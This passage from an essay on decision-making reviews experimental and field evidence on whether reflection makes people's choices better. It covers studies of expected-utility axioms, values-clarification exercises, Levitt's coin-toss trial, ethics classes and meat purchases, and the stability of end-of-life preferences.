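The proofs in earlier sections assume an agent that maximises expected utility, so its choices must obey certain axioms. One is transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Another is independence. If the nurse prefers the new job to staying put, she should also prefer a coin toss between the new job and a year's paid leave to a coin toss between staying put and the same leave.

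Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that agents who violate independence will sometimes turn down free information. If people would correct their violations on reflection, the proofs still describe how they want to choose, but the proofs may not apply to people who stand by their violations.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted each of six axioms to make a choice for them. Real money depended on the answer. About 85 per cent accepted a typical axiom. To check that people were not agreeing with everything, the experimenters also offered rules that prescribed the opposite, and only about 10 per cent accepted those.

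The participants then chose between lotteries. People who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as people who had not. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their choices, and let them change either, both or neither.

| Rule | Changed the choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
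| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposites of the axioms | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed both or made changes that still broke the rule.)

When people resolved a conflict with an axiom, they usually decided that their choices had been wrong. The evidence is weakest for independence, the axiom that matters most here, because people left nearly half of those conflicts unresolved. Some may have done so because they were tired, since in a version with more conflicts to review, people left 33 per cent of the first ones and 65 per cent of the last ones unresolved.

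In an online experiment with 500 people, participants still preferred independence to its opposite when choosing rules, by 75 per cent to 25. But when they reviewed conflicts between their choices and a rule, they changed their choices to fit the rule 31 per cent of the time, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. So this version gives no evidence that reviewing a conflict leads people towards the more sensible rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants pay less attention and understand the task less well.

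In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball recruited 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and 237 of them returned for a second session two to four weeks later. Participants saw the same gamble in different forms, for example as a single lottery or as one lottery followed by another. When a participant's answers differed, the experimenters asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations.

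Among participants who attended both sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the possible number, and violations of transitivity fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. The experimenters also asked participants to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent. Participants changed only 1.9 per cent of these, compared with 46 per cent of the inconsistent pairs, so they were not changing their answers merely because the experimenters had asked them to reconsider. They may still have guessed that the experimenters disapproved of inconsistency, because the wording on the screen pointed it out.

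People can become more consistent without getting closer to what they want. The nurse, for example, could make all her answers agree by always taking the first option on the page. Benjamin and colleagues therefore checked whether participants made the same choices in both sessions. Initial choices matched 68.1 per cent of the time and reconsidered choices 72.2 per cent, which is some evidence that participants were converging on stable preferences. But this improvement is small compared with the fall in inconsistencies, so much of the gain in consistency did not carry over from one session to the next.

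When participants revised an inconsistent pair of choices, they said 46 per cent of the time that they had made a mistake at first. In another 38 per cent of cases, they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that people had come to understand their preferences better. It could equally mean that their preferences had changed, in which case the earlier choice was not an error.

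On average, reconsidering did not clearly make people more or less willing to take risks. A statistical model showed no systematic change, and a simpler count showed only a slight drift towards riskier options. These results are closer to what the refinement reflection principle requires than those of the poster study. This may be because Benjamin and colleagues asked people to compare their own choices, while Wilson and colleagues asked them to produce explanations, which favoured whatever was easy to put into words.

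### Violations that people stand by

Participants in Benjamin and colleagues' study did not correct every kind of inconsistency. Some chose differently when they had given up a sure payment to reach the decision. The rate of this inconsistency was 13.9 per cent at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. Classical theory treats the forgone payment as irrelevant, but some people apparently care about what they could have had.

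Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, designed an experiment in which such feelings could affect the choice. One of their questions offered these two lotteries, with payoffs in euros:

| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Second lottery | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Each lottery has a 20 per cent chance of paying €30. The first has a 42 per cent chance of paying €9 and the second only a 38 per cent chance, so an expected utility maximiser who likes money must take the first. But if the last column comes up, someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and knows she could have had €30. A person who dreads that might prefer the second.

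Herweg and colleagues tested 237 people in Bonn on four axioms. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence might have made the axioms look good by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Participants could revise any of their answers, whether or not their choices conflicted with an axiom they had accepted. Initial support ranged from 83 per cent for the axiom against taking a worse lottery, like the second one above, to 40 per cent for branch independence, which is closely related to independence.

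About a quarter of the behaviour violated an axiom in a way that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. Of these violations, 70 per cent were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. When the violation was choosing a worse lottery, mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common.

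These results look very different from Nielsen and Rehbeck's, but the two experiments partly measured different things. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked for revisions only from people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues included people who had never wanted the axiom. People who accept an axiom may usually want to follow it, even if many people don't accept it. The experiments also differ in their lotteries, wording and method of revision, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed to the gap in results.

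If someone rejects an axiom of expected utility theory after seeing what it implies, expected utility is the wrong standard for judging whether reflection has helped them. If the nurse would feel terrible on learning that day shifts had been available, her aversion to finding out may be one of her values. She could include that feeling in the outcomes, rating "night shifts, knowing that I could have had days" lower than night shifts without that knowledge. Her preferences would then fit the theory, but information could make her worse off by lowering the value of an outcome.

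### Exercises that help patients clarify their values

Patients often have to choose between treatments with different benefits and harms. A man with early prostate cancer, for instance, may have to weigh a lower risk of the cancer spreading against a higher risk of incontinence. Some clinics use exercises that ask patients to state or rate what matters to them before they decide.

*Clarifying Values*, a 2021 review by Holly Witteman and colleagues, examined randomised trials of exercises meant to help patients clarify their values. It included 33 articles covering 43 methods. Patients who did an explicit exercise were 4 percentage points less likely than those who did none to choose an option that conflicted with their stated values.

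The exercises also reduced decisional conflict, a measure of how unsure and uninformed patients feel about a choice, by a fifth of a standard deviation. A typical patient who did an exercise therefore felt less conflict than about 58 per cent of those who did not. The benefit is small but fairly dependable, though Ann's case showed that a person can feel surer without choosing better.

How well a choice matches the patient's stated values seems a more direct test, but an exercise can improve the match in two ways. It can help her act on what she cares about, or it can change what she says she cares about just before she chooses. The women in the poster study who wrote down their reasons ended up less satisfied, even though they would have passed this test easily. The opinions implied by their reasons had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ratings they gave a few minutes later.

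The same problem affects multicriteria decision analysis, the method that did best in Witteman and colleagues' review. The patient weights each consideration and scores each treatment on it, and the weighted scores are added up to find the treatment with the highest total. A patient who follows the calculation will almost automatically choose in line with her weights, whether or not the weights are right. In Wilson and Schooler's second study, rating every attribute of every course made students' choices agree less with expert opinion. Both findings can hold, because a choice can fit someone's stated weights better and still be one that other people would advise against.

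Later regret would be a useful check, and Witteman and colleagues asked researchers to report it in future trials. In a 2024 Cochrane review of 209 trials, Dawn Stacey and colleagues found that decision aids, which usually combine medical information with some help in clarifying values, made little or no difference to regret. The aids did help patients understand the options, so their other benefits may come more from learning facts than from reflecting on values.

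### Philosophers and the order of questions

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers, who examine moral judgements for a living, are less susceptible than students or patients to superficial influences on their values. They gave philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one, and varied the order of the cases.

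They also used a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, while another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In a second version, participants read instead that 400 people will die under the first programme. The two descriptions are equivalent, but people choose the certain option more often when they read about lives saved.

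Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' answers depended on the order and wording of the cases at least as much as other academics' answers did. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways to describe it, but this did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected.

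The delay was short, so the experiment cannot show what a month of careful thought would do. But it supports Connie Rosati's worry about the order in which people consider things, and suggests that training in ethics may not remove the problem.

Benjamin and colleagues' participants saw two descriptions of the same choice side by side, with their own conflicting answers, and corrected many of the conflicts, whereas Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants had to imagine the other description for themselves. The nurse might therefore do better to write down her rating after thinking about the job in one order, repeat this in the other order on another day, and then compare the two ratings.

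### Predicting which choices are noisy

People would benefit from knowing in advance which of their preferences are unreliable. Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang proposed a measure in 2024, in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*. They argue that two options are harder to compare when choosing between them requires larger tradeoffs. For options with several attributes, ease of comparison depends on the ratio

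|Σ dᵢ| / Σ |dᵢ|,

where dᵢ is the difference in utility between the options on attribute i. The ratio is 1 if one option is at least as good on every attribute, and near 0 if large advantages and disadvantages almost cancel.

Suppose the nurse compares several offers with staying put, which is worth 9 to her:

| Offer | Pay | Evenings | Net difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job, shifts not specified | +5 | −4 | +1 | 0.11 |
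| New job, day shifts | +5 | −1 | +4 | 0.67 |
| New job, night shifts | +5 | −7 | −2 | 0.17 |
| Present job with a small pay rise | +1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

The first and last offers are both worth 1 more than staying put, but she is much more likely to misjudge the first. In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, measures of this kind predicted when people would make errors, contradict their own earlier choices and feel unsure of their answers. This held for options with several attributes, for lotteries and for payments at different times.

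The measure gives another reason to try dividing an option when a comparison stays difficult. The new job with day shifts is much easier to compare with staying put than the new job as a whole is. The job with night shifts is only slightly easier to compare, so dividing an option will not always help much.

To calculate the ratio, she needs to know roughly how much the money and the evenings matter to her, which may be what she is unsure about. The ratio also doesn't measure how much she would lose by choosing wrongly. If every number in the first row were ten times as large, the ratio would still be 0.11, but she would lose 10 instead of 1. She has most reason to look for a better way of dividing her options when the ratio is low and the numbers are large.

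## Field trials, surveys and follow-up studies

Most of the experiments on reflection used small choices, such as which poster to take home, and ended within a few weeks. The nurse's decision will affect years of her life. Evidence about decisions on that scale comes from a few field trials and from surveys that measure the same people's values more than once.

### Letting a coin decide

Because experimenters cannot order people to leave their jobs or partners, the economist Steven Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, invited people who could not make up their minds to toss a coin. In 2013 he advertised a website on Reddit, in the press, and through his Freakonomics podcast and blog. Visitors picked a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", and tossed a virtual coin. One result meant they should make the change within two months, and the other meant they should leave things as they were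 for at least that long. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses and surveyed participants two and six months later. About 30 per cent had named a friend or relative whom he could survey too.

After two months, 63 per cent of those who replied had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. The toss had less influence on decisions that outside raters considered important, such as quitting a job, ending a relationship or having a child.

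After six months, people who had made an important change were about 1 point happier, on a ten-point scale, than people who had not. But people who made changes also tended to be younger and less often married, so the change may not have caused the difference. Levitt's coin toss avoids this problem because it assigned people at random to change or stay. He estimates that people assigned to make an important change were about 0.24 points happier after six months than people assigned to stay. Only about 11.2% of people acted differently because of the coin. If they account for the whole difference, the change made them 0.24/0.112, or about 2.15 points, happier on average.

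| | Extra share who made the change because of the coin | Effect of the change on happiness after two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important decisions | 11% | 0.55 (±0.97) | 2.15 (±1.28) |
| Less important decisions | 30% | −0.07 (±0.23) | −0.08 (±0.38) |

(The first column is for six months, and the brackets give 95 per cent margins of error.)

The results for single questions are much less reliable. Quitting a job appears to add 5.2 points of happiness, which is hard to believe on a ten-point scale. The coin changed only about 7 in 100 of those decisions, and dividing by 0.07 turns a small random difference in happiness into a large estimate. The method also assumes that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. If the discouragement of being told to stay left people 0.05 points less happy six months later, that alone would add about 0.45 to the estimate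 for important decisions.

The participants were unusual in that all were willing to let a coin influence their choice. They also tended to be young, male and highly educated, and many were already fans of Levitt's work. About four in ten of those who named no friend completed neither later survey. Levitt used the friends' answers to look for bias in who replied. These answers suggested that people who had followed the coin were more likely to reply, so it probably influenced behaviour less than the surveys suggest. He found no sign that happy people were especially likely to reply if the coin toss had favoured change, a bias that would have distorted the happiness result much more. Friends also agreed that people who had made changes were happier, but there were too few friends to check the estimate based on the coin toss.

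### Too much thought, or too much caution?

People who are truly undecided should on average do about equally well whichever option they take. Since those who changed did better, Levitt concludes that people favour the status quo too strongly. In an Oxford University Press news release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he advises anyone who cannot decide to "choose the action that represents a change".

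Both groups got their instructions at the same point in their deliberation, so the trial compares changing with staying. It doesn't test the effect of deciding earlier, and so doesn't show that people deliberate too long. Levitt considers whether his participants had put off changes they obviously needed, but replies that such people should have felt much better within two months, and his participants did not.

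Delay and caution can still occur together, since the nurse keeps her present job while she deliberates, but they need different remedies. If she always underrates a change by 2, neither another week of thought with the same habit nor deciding today will correct the error. She should add 2 to her rating of the new job. Such a bias also limits the advice to stop thinking when two options remain tied, because a long tie suggests that the options are about equally good only if her ratings don't unfairly favour one of them.

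Happiness may also be the wrong measure for some of these choices. Someone who stays in an unhappy marriage for her children may be less happy than if she had left, but she may still have chosen what she valued more.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Levitt's trial changed what people did without asking them to reconsider their values. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, asked students to think about a value and then looked at what they bought for lunch. Their study covered four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. In one week, about half the students read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch a short video at home. The others did the same with an argument for giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the meat group to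 buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to exclude small snacks and drinks.

| | Meat group | Charity group |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases containing meat, before the class | 52% | 52% |
| Purchases containing meat, after the class | 45% | 52% |
| Students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |
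| Students who used a free meal voucher for a meatless meal | 10% | 10% |

The fall in meat purchases lasted at least several weeks and came from many students eating slightly less meat. Only one student seems to have become vegetarian. The vouchers showed no effect, but only a third of students used them, so that test could easily have missed a small effect.

It is less clear that the students ate less meat because they had changed their minds. Their opinions about factory farming correlated only weakly with what they bought (−0.13). The article may have persuaded them, the video may have upset them, or they may have copied their teaching assistants, since everyone who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian. Assignment to the two groups was also only partly random.

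In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), the teaching assistants had varied diets, and meat purchases fell from 51 to 42 per cent. This makes it less likely that the first result depended on vegetarian teachers. But the researchers had receipts for only 113 of these students, and compared them with students who had not taken the courses. The follow-up also describes a trial by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who taught economics students about the effects of meat on health and the climate. Meat purchases fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to roughly their earlier level by the end of the year.

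Years of reflection do not seem to have a larger effect. In earlier studies, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors on many measures, including charitable giving and keeping in touch with their mothers. Philosophy professors were much more likely than others to say that eating meat is wrong, but reported eating about as much of it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that professors may be more settled in their habits than students, or may conform to what their peers do.

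These trials test whether reflecting on a value changes conduct, but not whether the change is an improvement. Most philosophers who write about meat think people should eat less of it when it is factory-farmed, and the researchers chose the topic partly because they could therefore predict which way the arguments would push. A student who shared Anna's original ratings would count every meatless lunch as a loss, and her receipts couldn't show whether she had corrected a mistake by changing what she ate.

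### Predicting how much one will change

Before deciding whether to reflect, people may have to guess how much their views could change. *The end of history illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. It compared, for example, what 30-year-olds predicted for the coming decade with what 40-year-olds reported about the last one. At every age, people expected to change much less than older people said they had. People were also willing to overpay for future chances to enjoy the things they liked now.

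In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, the psychology writer Christian Jarrett (2013) objects that the study relied on people's memories of their earlier selves. If 40-year-olds exaggerate how different they used to be, the 30-year-olds' predictions could be right. To find out, researchers would have to record people's values and predictions, then measure their values again ten years later.

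David Berreby describes another objection, raised by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose each of a person's five favourite things has a 30 per cent chance of changing within ten years. Her best guess for each is that it will stay the same, but the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. She can therefore predict no change on every question and still expect some change overall. According to Berreby, only the personality study compared past and future change on equal terms.

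A similar problem arises when people are unsure which way they will change. Suppose the nurse rates the job at 10 and staying put at 11. A week of thought will move her rating of the job up or down by d, with equal chance, and leave the other rating unchanged. Her best single prediction of next week's job rating is 10, whatever d is. A researcher could mistake that prediction for a belief that her rating won't change.

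The refinement reflection principle concerns only this average, so she satisfies it however large d is. But the value of the week depends on d. If d is above 1, the week is worth ½(d − 1) to her, provided she can trust her later ratings. Suppose she thinks d is 2 when it is really 4. She will value the week at 0.5 when it is worth 1.5, and if taking it means giving up something she values at 1, she will wrongly skip it. People who underestimate how far their ratings will move will therefore undervalue reflection, even if they are right that they cannot predict the direction.

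Sometimes they can predict it, as the poster study showed. A student who has seen the results of the meat trials should likewise expect such a class to lower her rating of meat.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a single decision. People's values may change over ten years because they marry, fall ill or move house, while a week of thought may change those values much less. Some of the change will also give people new commitments, and theories of changing selves differ on whether that is a gain.

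### Wishes recorded before the end of life

Doctors sometimes have to act on values that a patient stated months or years earlier. In advance care planning, people say which treatments, such as resuscitation or a ventilator, they would want if they become too ill to say. Such planning works best if their wishes stay the same.

Earlier reviews, including one by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues in 2014, concluded that most people's end-of-life preferences were fairly stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 newer studies, with 5,711 patients in total, and reaches a different conclusion. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences during the study. Murali and colleagues suggest that earlier reviews found more stability because they relied on studies that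 asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

Part of the difference comes from how the studies count changes. A patient counts as unstable if she changes her answer even once, so the more often researchers ask, the more instability they will find. If each patient had a 15 per cent chance of changing her answer between one interview and the next, 15 per cent would change in a study with two interviews and 62 per cent in a study with seven. Some of those patients might have had one bad day and then returned to their original answer.

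Other changes may reflect something the patient has learned. Murali and colleagues found that changes in preference were linked to patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, perhaps because they now knew what a hospital stay was like. In another, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to put quality of life first. In a third, those who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. In three trials, planning interventions between interviews made no significant difference to whether patients changed their preferences, so structured reflection did not clearly make those preferences more or less stable.

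Some values are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At least 80 per cent gave stable answers about the importance of comfort, independence and three other aims, but only 61 per cent did so about extending life. This may be partly because people can easily go on saying that comfort matters. Living longer can require giving up some comfort or independence, and that trade-off may look different as an illness progresses. People who are still well face a further difficulty, because they often have to answer questions about illnesses they can only imagine. Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021), in *Same, same, but different?*, note that much of the research relies on such hypothetical cases.

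Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to make decisions as they arise, instead of relying on old documents. This is sensible while the patient can still take part, but once she cannot, an old record may be the best guide available. If 30 per cent of patients have changed their minds since recording a choice between two treatments, the record is still right for the other 70 per cent, and a doctor should prefer it to the guess of a relative who would be right 60 per cent of the time.

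A patient's latest answer isn't always the best one. If she refused a ventilator in four conversations and accepted it in a fifth, just after a frightening night, her doctor should ask again when she is calmer. If she changed her mind after a week on a ventilator, her new answer deserves more weight than her four refusals. A record would therefore be more useful if it included the date of each conversation and her reasons, as well as her choice.

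### Field and laboratory evidence

Field studies can measure how people's lives go after a decision. In Levitt's trial, the effect on happiness became clear only at six months, so a phone call after 25 days, as in the poster study, would probably have missed it. Receipts can also show what people do when they don't know anyone is checking. Repeated interviews with patients suggest that two sessions a few weeks apart, as in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment, may make preferences look more settled than they are.

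Laboratory experiments isolate the effect of reflection better than follow-up studies do. When a patient changes her answer over six months, the cause could be further thought, pain, fear or new information. Participants in Benjamin and colleagues' study revised their choices within a single session, when little else in their lives could have changed.

Trials of values-clarification exercises have some of both advantages, because they randomly assign some patients who face real decisions to reflect on their values. For a choice like the nurse's, researchers could adapt Levitt's website so that the coin flip assigned people either to decide today or to think for another month. They could then survey both groups a year later to learn whether the extra month had left people more satisfied, though not whether it had changed what satisfied them.
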